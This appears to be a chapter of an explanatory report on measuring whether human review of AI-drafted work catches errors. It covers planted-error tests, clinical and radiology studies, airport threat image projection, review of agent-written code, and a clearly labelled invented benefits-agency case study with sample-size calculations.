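An office can find its catch rate by grading saved drafts alongside the final versions, but only if the graders find enough errors. If 2% of drafts are wrong, they have to grade about 5,000 drafts to find 100 errors. They may also overlook the same mistakes as the reviewers. The office can instead put errors into drafts on purpose and count how many the reviewers correct.

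A planted error supplies one of the missing counterfactuals, because the investigator knows what the draft got wrong and that the error would have gone out if nobody had changed it. If the final version is right, the reviewer changed the outcome.

Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recommends this test to any executive who reports human oversight as a safeguard. Audit guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO's *Human review*, lists a similar optional check that review is meaningful, "mystery shopping exercises" with deliberately misleading information.

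### How to run the test

The planted errors should be ones that the system really makes. The office can find these in complaints, appeals and earlier grading, and can reuse actual errors from closed cases. The planted errors should include omissions. *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, by Biro and Ratwani, describes a simulation at MedStar Health, an American hospital group, in which pairs of people read out scripts of real clinic conversations while two AI scribes took notes. There were 127 errors in 31 of the 44 draft notes. Omissions were the most common error, and Biro and Ratwani point out that they can be harder to spot than false statements.

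The office then has to decide how many errors to plant. Suppose ten reviewers each handle 50 drafts a day. Planting errors in 1% of drafts gives five a day, or 100 in 20 working days, and each reviewer sees one about every two days. A higher rate gives faster results, but reviewers may notice that the drafts have become worse.

Reviewers should not know which drafts contain planted errors, so these drafts must arrive in the same queue as the others and look the same. Software can keep a version of each draft without the planted error and choose at random which version the reviewer gets. Reviewers' edits to the versions without it show how often they would have changed the passage where the error would have been anyway.

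In live work, a planted error must not reach anyone. After the reviewer signs a draft containing one, the software can hold it until a second person has checked the final text. If the software fails, the letter should stay unsent. The safeguard also has to cover anything else the reviewer does because of the draft, such as entering a wrong amount in the payment system or phoning the claimant. The office should leave urgent cases out of the test, because the second check takes time.

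A planted error counts as caught only if the reviewer corrects it in the final version, or stops the draft and reports the problem. Editing another part of the letter doesn't count, nor does replacing one wrong amount with another. The office also needs to count the errors that reviewers introduce into sound drafts, because otherwise someone who rewrites everything could look like an excellent reviewer.

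### Faulty replies to patients

Biro, Ratwani and their colleagues published the best-known test of this kind for generative AI in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They gave 20 practising primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit. Four of the drafts were faulty:

- One had a typing error in the name of a medication.
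- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
- One understated the urgency of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug and missed diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, reports that at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four faulty drafts, and that physicians missed two-thirds of them on average. Only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that only five flagged the missed diabetic emergency.

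Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. An office that relied on its edit log would count those physicians as having intervened.

As in the Colorado trial, the participants' opinions did not reflect these results. In a survey afterwards, 75% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use and 90% agreed that they were trustworthy. Most of the drafts were sound, so a favourable overall opinion was not unreasonable.

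The four errors are a small and mixed sample. Spotting a misspelled drug name and spotting a missed emergency require different skills, and the two errors have very different consequences. The average catch rate of one-third therefore describes these drafts better than it describes physicians' reviewing in general.

### From a catch rate to an effect

By the error identity, the reduction in the error rate from review equals the drafts' error rate times the catch rate, minus the rate at which reviewers introduce errors. To calculate this reduction, the office also needs to know how often real drafts are wrong, which it can't learn from planted errors.

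Suppose a benefits office plants 100 wrong facts and 100 omissions in its drafts. It also grades a sample of ordinary drafts to estimate how common each type of error is.

| Type of error | Share of real drafts | Planted errors caught | Drafts that review corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |
| Omission | 6% | 20% | 1.2% |
| Total | 8% | | 2.4% |

Reviewers caught 40% of the planted errors but would catch only 30% of real ones, because omissions, which they catch less often, make up a larger share of real errors than of planted ones. If 100 drafts contain 8 real errors, reviewers would correct 2.4 of them, but applying the 40% rate would put the figure at 3.2.

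If reviewers also introduce errors into 1% of sound drafts, which make up 92% of the total, they add about 0.9 errors per 100 drafts. Review would then lower the error rate from 8% to about 6.5%. If the office graded 500 sound drafts, the margin of error for introduced errors would be about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for corrections. Planting more errors would add little precision to the overall result, because the main uncertainty comes from the sound drafts.

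Introduced errors can outweigh the catches even when reviewers are experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Since 70% of those 40 suggestions were right, the accuracy figures imply roughly the following effects of review:

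| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall | Effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | −8 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | −6 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | +1 point |

The very experienced radiologists corrected nearly half of the wrong suggestions, but they were barely more accurate than if they had accepted every suggestion, because they also disagreed with nearly a fifth of the right ones. Some of this may be ordinary disagreement between radiologists, since the rating scale has several categories. If only 7% of suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, accepting every suggestion would have been 93% accurate, and review by even the most experienced group would have lowered that to about 80%.

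### Why a catch rate may not transfer

Planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. If someone changes a payment from $400 to $600 in a finished letter, the new figure may contradict the next paragraph, whereas a language model that misreads the file may repeat the wrong figure throughout and give a plausible reason for it. Planted errors can also be harder to find if the investigators pick subtle mistakes to challenge the reviewers. To check how realistic the planted errors are, the office can mix them with real ones and ask experienced staff to tell them apart. If the staff can't do better than chance, the planted errors are probably realistic enough.

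The MedStar scribe test avoided the problem by scripting the conversation instead of planting errors. The researchers therefore knew what each note should contain and could identify the mistakes the scribes made on their own. A benefits office could do the same with invented claims whose correct outcome it has settled beforehand, but it would have to run many claims to collect enough errors.

Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Medical Economics quotes the patient-message researchers' suggestion that a run of sound drafts led to "vigilance decrement", a lapse in the physicians' attention. This is plausible, but the simulation couldn't test it because it used only one error rate. If the suggestion is right, physicians would do worse in practice, where errors seem to be rarer. In the simulation, 22% of drafts were faulty, while Mass General Brigham, another American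 hospital group, reports that 7% of replies drafted by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, would have been unsafe without editing. An office can test the idea by randomly assigning reviewers to receive planted errors in either 1% or 5% of their drafts.

Simulations also leave out backlogs, interruptions and real patients. A doctor with 40 messages waiting may read less carefully than one in a study, but a doctor who knows the patient may notice things that a study participant can't. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) found that clinicians in live pilots needed to edit nearly all the drafts they used. Hu and colleagues found that clinicians also ignore most drafts.

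This low use can greatly change the result. If clinicians use a fifth of drafts, choose them without regard to quality, and miss two-thirds of the errors in them, about 13 of every 100 faulty drafts lead to a faulty reply. If they used every draft, about 67 would. But the replies they write themselves can also contain errors, which a test of drafts doesn't measure.

A Hawthorne effect is likely even outside a simulation, because staff will soon hear that some drafts are fake and will review more carefully. A month-long test may therefore overstate how many errors reviewers usually catch. An office can avoid this problem by permanently planting errors at a low rate, so that the extra care becomes part of its reviewers' normal work.

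### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have long used fake threats to test the security officers who screen luggage. Bombs and guns rarely turn up in bags, so an officer could work for years without showing whether they would spot one. Threat image projection solves this by adding a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon or explosive to the image of a real passenger's bag. Many countries require it (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

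The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses the system to measure officers' performance, keep them attentive and give them practice with items they rarely see, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by GAO, the US Congress's watchdog. Managers check the results monthly, and officers must take remedial training if the percentage of images they identify falls below a target that the TSA keeps secret.

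The programme therefore changes the behaviour it measures. This helps security, but it means the scores don't show how officers would perform without the false images. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that some of the images look unrealistic, because of visual flaws or implausible combinations of threat and bag. An officer could learn to spot the flaws instead of the weapons, and a reviewer of drafts could likewise learn to recognise the style of whoever plants the errors.

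GAO found that the national data on results were incomplete in every year it examined, from 2009 to 2014, partly because airports' software was incompatible and could not upload results automatically. When the TSA analysed several months of results in 2017, it concluded that the false images were effective at keeping officers vigilant but of little use for designing training, because the system inserts them at random. An office that wants to learn which errors its reviewers need help with should therefore plan from the start to plant enough errors of each type.

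The TSA also sends people through checkpoints with prohibited items. These covert tests cover the whole checkpoint, including the body scanners and bag searches, while a projected image tests only the officer at the X-ray screen. A benefits office could run a similar test by submitting an invented claim and checking the decision. That would test the AI, the reviewer and any later checks together, though it wouldn't show which of them had caught a problem. Covert tests can also mislead. In 2015 the TSA decided that earlier results from one programme were unreliable and the pass rates probably too high. It then hired a contractor to run independent tests, a sensible precaution for any office whose managers would otherwise be testing their own teams.

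### What the person would have done alone

A planted error shows what would have happened without the reviewer, but not without the AI. Fifteen of the 20 physicians failed to flag the missed diabetic emergency, but none of them answered that message without a draft, so it is unclear whether the draft steered them away from a diagnosis they would have made alone or they would have missed it anyway.

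Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, collected the missing comparison for half of their participants. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The AI's recommendations were one-word classifications rather than drafted text. The physicians had read that the AI was 96% accurate, but the researchers had edited its recommendations by hand so that 90% were right in the first ten cases, 60% in the second ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten, the sound and its picture also came from different recordings, as a further sign of malfunction.

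In the first block, the physicians' final answers were right 81% of the time. Accepting every recommendation would have given 90%, so review nearly doubled the error rate, from 10% to 19%. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, 58% of final answers were right. Because there were only two possible answers, this means the physicians caught 58% of the errors. Guessing without the AI would have been right 50% of the time on average.

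Half of the physicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. These first answers did not become less accurate as the AI got worse, and in the last three blocks they were more accurate than the final answers. In the last block, review therefore raised accuracy by 58 percentage points compared with the AI alone, but seeing the recommendation lowered it compared with the physician alone. A test that recorded only the catch rate would have shown the gain from review but not the loss from seeing the recommendation.

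Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation did no better than those who saw it first. In the last block, their final answers were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. The gap has a margin of error of about 14 points, so answering first may not have made things worse. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians came to doubt themselves more than the AI, because their confidence in their own first answers fell faster than their trust in the system. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly whether anything had changed.

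The collapse was much more abrupt than most real malfunctions, and every physician completed the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could have affected the results. The mismatched sound and picture also make it hard to tell what drove the results in the last block. But an office can add the comparison with first answers to its own test. It can randomly assign reviewers to receive the draft with the planted error, the draft without the error, or the case file alone. The third group shows whether reviewers would have made the same mistake without a draft.

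## Testing review of AI-written code

Software teams already keep most of the records that a benefits office would have to start collecting. A programmer or an AI agent proposes a change to a program by opening a **pull request**, a page that shows the new code beside the old and lets colleagues comment. The author revises the code, and someone then closes the request or **merges** it, which adds the change to the shared program. If a merged change causes trouble, the team can **revert** it by making another change that undoes it. Sites such as GitHub log the submitted versions, comments and decisions, with names and times.

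Code also has an advantage over letters because a programmer can rebuild and run a rejected version of a program. There is also plenty of AI-written code to study. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September, up from 17% in March.

### Choosing an outcome for code

Whether a change was merged is a poor measure of its quality, because merging is the reviewers' own decision. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which a merge said little about the quality of the code that followed. The alternatives have flaws too:

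| Outcome | Main flaws |
|---|---|
| Tests passed | Tests cover only the problems that someone thought of, and the agent may have written them itself |
| Reverts | Teams revert some sound changes as a precaution, and repair many faulty ones without a revert |
| Later bug fixes | Heavily used code attracts more fixes, and it can be hard to tell which change caused a bug |
| Security flaws | A flaw can stay hidden for years, and code looks worse the harder people search it |
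| Incidents, such as outages | They are rare, and hard to trace when several changes go live together |

Growth in the number of merges can also distort a revert rate. Suppose a team merges 100 changes in May and 200 in June, and reverts 5 of the May changes in June. Reverts then equal 2.5% of June's merges, although 5% of May's changes were bad.

All of these outcomes except the test results raise the selective labels problem again, because only merged code can fail in use. A team can partly solve it by running the same tests, including tests written later, on both the agent's first version and the merged version.

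The choice of tests can determine whether review appears to make a difference. Suppose an agent's first version of a payment program has two bugs, one with negative amounts and one with leap years. The reviewer catches the first and misses the second. When the leap-year bug causes trouble months later, the team fixes it and adds a test for it. Both the first version and the merged version fail that test. Nobody writes a test for negative amounts, because the merged program handled them correctly. The later tests therefore show no benefit from review, even though the reviewer removed one of the two bugs.

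Tests based on the reviewers' comments would be biased toward the reviewed version. It is better for someone who has seen neither version to write the tests from the task description. Even then, the first version may fail a test only because the reviewer later renamed something the test refers to, so a person has to check the failures. Passing the tests is also weak evidence that the next programmer will understand the code.

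*Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) compares accepted and rejected code changes on a large scale. The researchers labelled changes "good" if engineers had accepted them and "bad" if not, then looked for statistical differences between the two groups. This method makes sense for checking a testing tool, but it assumes that the engineers' decisions were informative, which a study of review has to test.

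### How people review agents' pull requests

People accept pull requests from AI agents less often than those from human programmers. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites comparisons within the same popular projects, and one in which pull requests made with Claude Code were accepted less often than others from the same people. According to *Merged, Not Measured*, most Claude Code requests were still merged, nearly half of those only after human revision.

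Estimates of how many AI-generated pull requests get any human review vary widely. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a 2026 finding that most receive none. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agents' pull requests without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the figure of about 14% for pull requests written by humans. The estimates may differ partly because the second study calculated a rate for each project before averaging, so that a few huge projects would not dominate.

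*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source projects for AI research and development, people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traceable AI use. The rate for those with traceable AI use was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the data by contributor. Among people operating fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%.

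*Reviewing Beyond the Change* cites an analysis in which the main problem among rejected requests with comments was code that did not work properly. It also cites a study that found many rejections had little to do with the code's quality: reviewers had abandoned the request, or it duplicated other work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

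More review activity doesn't necessarily mean more improvement. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that pull requests with more review activity were more likely to be merged if a human wrote them, and less likely if an agent did. It seems more likely that reviewers spend time on human requests they intend to accept and on agents' requests that have problems than that review helps one group and hurts the other.

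The best evidence on defects after merging comes from *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026), which followed 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents and 5,044 from humans in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes as for the human ones. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' changes would. The agent that wrote the original code also wrote the fix in 69.6% of cases.

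This comparison covers only merged code, so it measures the bugs that remained after any review. Without the bug rate in the first versions, we can't tell from the 1.62 figure whether reviewers removed most of the agents' bugs or none of them.

### Rollouts and rule changes

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used a staggered rollout across 718 firms to estimate the effects of adopting coding agents. Adoption raised the number of pull requests by 23%. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. These results do not show how review affected the code.

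*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test, because human review declined sharply at the company studied. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
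|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Reverts and follow-up fixes stayed flat, but several things changed at once, so this doesn't show that the lost human reviews had no effect. AI was writing far more of the code, the models were improving, and automated reviewers had taken over part of the work. Better drafts could have hidden the harm from weaker review. The study's staggered design can't separate these influences, because it compares developers who had started using AI with colleagues who hadn't, and the shift to automated review reached both groups at the same time. He and colleagues also caution that their quality measures cover a short period and miss many defects.

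*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that merges some code changes without human review, using a rule that resembles a threshold design. A model scores each change for risk, a language model reads the code, and other checks exclude sensitive files. Meta relaxed the risk cutoff so that the safest 50% of changes could qualify instead of the safest 25%. Changes that went through RADAR had a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production incident rate.

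RADAR picks changes because they look safe, so those rates would be low even if human review prevented many incidents elsewhere. Adams and colleagues say the comparison is not causal. They also had experts examine the incidents, and the experts apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This opinion addresses the counterfactual, but the experts already knew what had gone wrong when they gave it.

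The change of cutoff could support a much better test. Code changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles of risk needed human review before the cutoff moved, and could skip it afterwards if they passed the other checks. Researchers could compare how the incident rate shifted for this group with how it shifted for riskier code, which people reviewed throughout. Adams and colleagues publish only overall rates, and they warn that other rules may have changed around the same time. A second Meta system, in which engineers review their own changes with AI help, is less suited to such a test. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) does not estimate the system's causal effects because engineers opted in.

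None of these studies isolates the effect of human review on AI-written code. Even before coding agents, *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) treated it as an open question whether code review improves software at all, and tried to replicate an influential result.

### Why participation counts don't answer the question

Companies often describe human oversight in terms of how much people take part. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, concludes that AI is automating some parts of AI research and development but humans remain involved. Their involvement doesn't show how the work would have turned out without them.

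Suppose people contribute to 90 of every 100 code changes at each of two companies. At the first, 80 of those 90 changes would have worked just as well if the agent had finished alone. At the second, only 10 would have. The participation rate is the same, but people improved at most 10 changes at the first company and at most 80 at the second.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures user participation in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

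Attributing a decision to someone doesn't show that they changed it. In the trial with analysts and a coding agent, a classifier might have credited the analysts with choices determined by a coin flip. Counting decisions also gives each one the same weight, though one instruction not to touch the customer database could matter more than fifty choices of file. Anthropic says it can't observe real-world outcomes, such as whether anyone used the code.

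### Steering before there is a draft to review

The Anthropic data show that much human influence comes before review. In a typical session, the user writes about four prompts, and Claude takes around ten actions after each one. By the time a pull request exists, the user may have rejected one approach and corrected another. Comparing the first submitted version with the merged one misses the effect of this steering, and could make the people on a team that steers well seem to contribute little.

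To measure the effect of human steering, a team can restore the program to its state at the start of a session and give the same agent the original prompt, with no further human input. The agent should run several times because its output varies. Suppose 60% of these unaided attempts pass independent tests, compared with 75% of the versions people submitted and 85% of the versions they merged. Steering then added 15 percentage points, and everything after submission added 10.

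This probably overstates the value of steering, because people write a short first prompt when they expect to correct the agent later, and would explain more if they had only one chance. The agent may also stop to ask a question, so the team needs a standard answer, such as "Use your own judgement."

Anthropic found that sessions with users rated as novices in the subject reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher, after adjusting for the type and value of the work. More knowledgeable users may steer Claude better, which may explain some of the difference. But models judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and they treated Claude having to correct the user as one sign of low expertise. A user could therefore be rated a novice because the session went badly for other reasons.

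### Automated reviewers and connected changes

A human reviewer of code usually works alongside automated tests and AI reviewers, so the relevant comparison is between those checks with and without the human. Suppose 10 of every 100 changes contain a bug, and the automated checks would catch 6 of the bugs while a person would catch 5, including 4 of the same ones. Human review then removes only one additional bug, even though the log might show the person's comments on all five. Running the first version of the code against later tests doesn't isolate the effect of human review either, because the author may have revised the code in response to a bot.

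How much human review overlaps with automated review depends on the tools. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% of 377 surveyed engineers and managers said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code the same agents had written. An agent may miss in review a mistake it overlooked while writing, which would leave more for a person to find. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the 47% may not be typical.

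Code changes also affect one another, unlike most benefits decisions. If a reviewer lets through a faulty date calculation, agents may reuse it in the next twenty changes. A reviewer who catches it and adds a warning to the agents' standing instructions improves later drafts, even those that somebody else reviews. Adams and colleagues also mention that automatically approving simple changes shortens the queue for the rest.

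One remedy is to randomise larger units, such as all the changes to one component of the program in one week. This costs precision, because changes within a unit tend to succeed or fail together. With m changes in each unit and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the sample is worth

effective number of changes = total changes / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 1,200 changes fall into 60 units of 20, and the correlation is 0.05, they carry as much information as about 615 independent changes.

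### A reviewer rotation

A team could estimate the effect of human review with a version of the reviewer-assignment design. Suppose it has five reviewers who can all handle the same components. It limits the trial to low-risk changes that are easy to undo and reviews all other changes as usual.

1. For each component and week, software draws one of six slots at random. Five are the reviewers, and the sixth has no human reviewer. Automated checks run in every slot.
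2. The software saves the first version of each pull request and the version that the team merges or rejects.
3. Someone who knows neither the slot nor the reviewers' comments writes tests from the task description and grades both versions. The team also tracks reverts, fixes and incidents for several months.
4. The team compares the share of tasks that end in faulty merged code between the sixth slot and the other five. It reports rejected and delayed changes separately, since a reviewer who blocks everything would otherwise look perfect.

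The comparison gives the effect of adding a human to the automated checks. It rests on a few assumptions:

- **The draw decides who reviews.** Colleagues will swap shifts, and authors may hold back a change until a lenient reviewer is on duty. The team should therefore count each change under the slot in force when the agent received the task, whoever reviewed it in the end.
- **Drafting stays the same.** Authors who know that nobody will check their work may steer the agent more carefully. The grades for the first versions would reveal this.
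- **Little carries over between units.** A bug caught in one component shouldn't change the results in another, or in the following week. Grading each change against the program as it stood when the request opened removes some of this influence, but not what agents and reviewers have learned.

The team compares outcomes directly, so it doesn't have to assume that reviewers differ only in strictness. If it can't accept a slot without a reviewer, it can still test whether outcomes depend on who reviews.

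With 1,200 changes, 200 of them in the sixth slot, and about 10% faulty, the margin of error would be roughly 4.6 percentage points if the changes were independent. Allowing for the correlation between changes raises it to 6.4 points. One team could therefore detect only a large effect, and several teams would have to pool their results to detect a modest one.

Large companies can run such trials. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023) describes randomised experiments at Meta that compared systems for suggesting reviewers. The researchers also tracked how long reviewers spent on each change, to check that a new system did not lead to rubber-stamping. Meta randomised the suggestions and not whether a change had a reviewer, so the experiments don't measure the effect of review itself.

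## A worked study of AI-drafted benefits decisions

The Eastmere Benefits Agency and all its figures are invented. The agency sends 60,000 decision letters a year. An AI system reads each claim and drafts a letter that grants or refuses the benefit, sets the amount and gives reasons. One of 50 officers then reviews the draft, changes it if necessary and signs it.

Eastmere's managers have two decisions to make. The finance director wants to save money by sending the drafts without review, and the contract for the AI system is up for renewal. Suppose the true error rates, which nobody at Eastmere knows yet, are 10% for the drafts, 7% for reviewed letters and 9% for the letters that officers would write unaided. Then:

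- effect of review = 7% − 10% = −3 percentage points
- effect of assistance = 7% − 9% = −2 percentage points

The finance director's proposal depends on the first figure, and the contract depends on the second. If Eastmere kept the AI but dropped the review, its error rate would be 10%, compared with 9% if it had never bought the system.

The 3-point reduction is a net figure. Of every 100 drafts, officers correct 4 of the 10 that are wrong and introduce an error into 1 of the 90 that are right.

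### Setting up the study

Eastmere first defines a letter as wrong if its decision, amount, dates or appeal instructions conflict with the benefit rules, given what the agency knew on the day the officer signed. Officers therefore have to record anything they learn outside the file. If an officer phones a claimant, hears that her son has moved out and changes the amount without recording the call, an auditor will mark a correct change as a mistake.

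The software saves the prompt, the model version, every draft, the final letter and how long the officer had the case open. If an officer asks for a second draft, the first one still counts as the unreviewed draft, because it would have gone out without an officer. The model version is saved because an update during the study could change the drafts' error rate before review.

In a random 5% of claims, or 3,000 a year, the software saves the draft but doesn't show it to the officer, to reveal what officers would do unaided.

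Auditors who don't handle any of these claims grade the letters against the files. They see one letter at a time in a standard layout, without knowing whether it is an AI draft, a reviewed letter or one written without AI. If an officer edited the draft, the same auditor grades both versions, several weeks apart. An unchanged draft is graded once, and that grade counts for both the draft and the reviewed letter.

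Before anyone sees a grade, Eastmere writes down and dates its plan for the analysis. The plan covers what counts as an error, how many cases to include and how to handle exceptions. For example, a claim stays in the unaided group even if the officer secretly used a chatbot. The plan also specifies the smallest effect that would matter. Eastmere's managers decide that review is worth its cost if it prevents at least one error per 100 letters.

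The agency should also state in the plan when it will look at the results. If managers test the data after each fifth of the sample and stop at the first significant result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%.

### How many letters to audit

Eastmere wants 80% power at the 5% significance level. The study would then have an 80% chance of detecting the true effect if it is as large as assumed, and a 5% chance of reporting an effect if there is none. Both calculations below therefore use the multiplier (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84.

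To measure the effect of review, auditors compare each final letter with its own draft. Let c be the share of drafts that officers correct, s the share they spoil, and d the difference between them:

cases needed = 7.84 × (c + s − d²) / d²

With c = 4%, s = 1% and d = 3%, this gives 7.84 × 0.0491 / 0.0009, or about 430 cases.

To measure the effect of assistance, auditors compare reviewed letters with unaided letters about different claims. With error rates p₁ and p₂:

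cases needed per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With rates of 7% and 9%, this gives 7.84 × 0.147 / 0.0004, or about 2,900 cases in each group.

The effect of review takes fewer cases to measure, partly because it is larger. All else being equal, a 2-point effect takes 2.25 times as many cases to detect as a 3-point effect. The rest of the difference comes from using each case as its own control. In a comparison of separate groups, one group may get more of the hard claims by chance. A draft and its final version concern the same claim, so neither set can contain harder claims than the other. In 95 of every 100 cases the two versions get the same grade, and only the other five add noise. If Eastmere compared drafts with final letters from different claims, it would need about 1,350 of each to detect the same 3 points.

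The full study would also take much more work than the audit. If officers edit 40% of drafts and each grade takes 15 minutes, auditing 430 cases means grading 430 final letters and 172 drafts, which would take one auditor about four weeks. The full study of 5,800 cases would take most of a year. It would include 2,900 reviewed letters with saved drafts, enough to estimate the effect of review to within 0.8 points.

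Eastmere could withhold fewer drafts if it audited more reviewed letters. With 2,000 unaided letters, it would need about 6,500 reviewed ones. But with fewer than about 1,600 unaided letters, no number of reviewed letters would be enough.

The figure of 430 is a minimum, for three reasons:

- It depends on guesses about c and s. If officers corrected 7% of drafts and spoiled 4%, the net effect would still be 3 points, but the study would need about 950 cases. A pilot of 100 cases would give a rough idea.
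- Auditors make mistakes. If they misjudge 2% of texts at random, the number needed rises to about 580. It would rise to about 800 if they graded unedited drafts and final letters separately, because they would sometimes give identical texts different grades.
- It covers only Eastmere's present officers. To predict how other officers would do, the agency has to allow for the similarity between cases that one person handled. With a correlation of 0.05 between those cases, it would need about 720.

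A sample of 430 also contains only about 43 wrong drafts, so the 40% catch rate would have a margin of error of 15 percentage points. Planting errors in drafts is a better way to find out which mistakes officers miss.

### Appeals and hardship

Eastmere can't pair appeals or hardship this way, because no claimant reacts to the saved draft. It has to compare claimants who received different letters.

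Eastmere can measure how AI assistance affects appeals by comparing reviewed drafts with the letters written unaided when drafts were withheld. If 5% of claimants appeal against unaided letters and 4% against reviewed ones, detecting the difference takes about 6,700 letters per group. The result would also be hard to interpret, since clearer letters may encourage justified appeals. To measure the effect of review on appeals, Eastmere would have to send some drafts unreviewed.

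An effect on hardship is even harder to detect, because most letters are right with or without review. Suppose a wrong letter raises the chance of rent arrears by 20 points. If review prevents 3 errors per 100 letters, it lowers the arrears rate by only 0.6 points. With a base rate of 15%, detecting that difference would take about 55,000 claimants in each group, or nearly two years of Eastmere's letters in total.

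When auditors find that a claimant got the wrong decision, the agency has to correct it. Audited claimants are therefore better protected than others, and their appeals and arrears don't show the effects of uncorrected errors. To measure those effects, Eastmere would have to follow up claimants whose letters it didn't audit, which means withholding more drafts.

### Three possible results

In 430 cases, officers corrected 17 drafts and introduced errors into 4, so the number with errors fell from 43 to 30. This is a reduction of 3.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 5. The finance director's proposal would probably add between 600 and 3,000 wrong letters a year. After a year, the auditors have found errors in 203 of 2,900 AI-drafted letters that officers reviewed and 261 of 2,900 that officers wrote unaided. AI assistance therefore lowers the error rate by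 2.0 points, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.4. Eastmere has good reason to keep its officers and, depending on the price, some reason to renew the contract.

In 2,900 cases, officers corrected 58 wrong drafts and made 58 correct drafts wrong. The estimated effect of review is therefore zero, with an interval from 0.7 percentage points better to 0.7 worse. Eastmere had decided in advance that it needed a benefit of at least 1 point, so it can conclude that review in its present form isn't worth the cost. But officers changed whether 116 letters were right, so they were not rubber-stamping the drafts. If they could learn to make the same corrections without adding mistakes, review would prevent 2 errors per 100 letters. The effect would also have been zero if they had signed every draft unread, but then the agency would have needed either a different remedy or no remedy at all.

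Eastmere audits only 150 cases, in which officers corrected 4 drafts and introduced errors into 4 others. The estimated benefit of review is again zero, but the interval runs from 3.7 points worse to 3.7 points better, which includes the true benefit of 3 points. The result supports neither keeping nor dropping review, so the agency should audit more cases before deciding. A manager could accurately report "no significant difference between drafts and reviewed letters", but the finance director might mistake this for support for dropping review.

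Even the largest of these samples provides little information about individual officers. With 2,900 cases and 50 officers, each officer reviews about 58 cases, including about six with wrong drafts, which is far too few to distinguish skill from luck.

### Questions for anyone who claims that review works

1. **What are you comparing the reviewed work with?** A fall from 9% to 7% is the effect of assistance at Eastmere, and says nothing about what would happen if the officers left.
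2. **How many sound drafts did reviewers spoil?** Someone who counted only corrections would credit Eastmere's officers with 4 points instead of 3, and with 2 points instead of none in the precise-zero case.
3. **How did you choose the cases?** Complaints over-represent the errors that reviewers missed, and a sample of edited letters leaves out the wrong drafts that they signed unchanged.
4. **Who decided what was an error, and what did they know?** Graders who can see which version an officer signed may give it the benefit of the doubt.
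5. **What is the margin of error?** If the answer is "the difference wasn't significant", ask how large a difference the study could have detected.
6. **Which model wrote the drafts?** A catch rate measured on last year's drafts may not apply to a new version with subtler errors.
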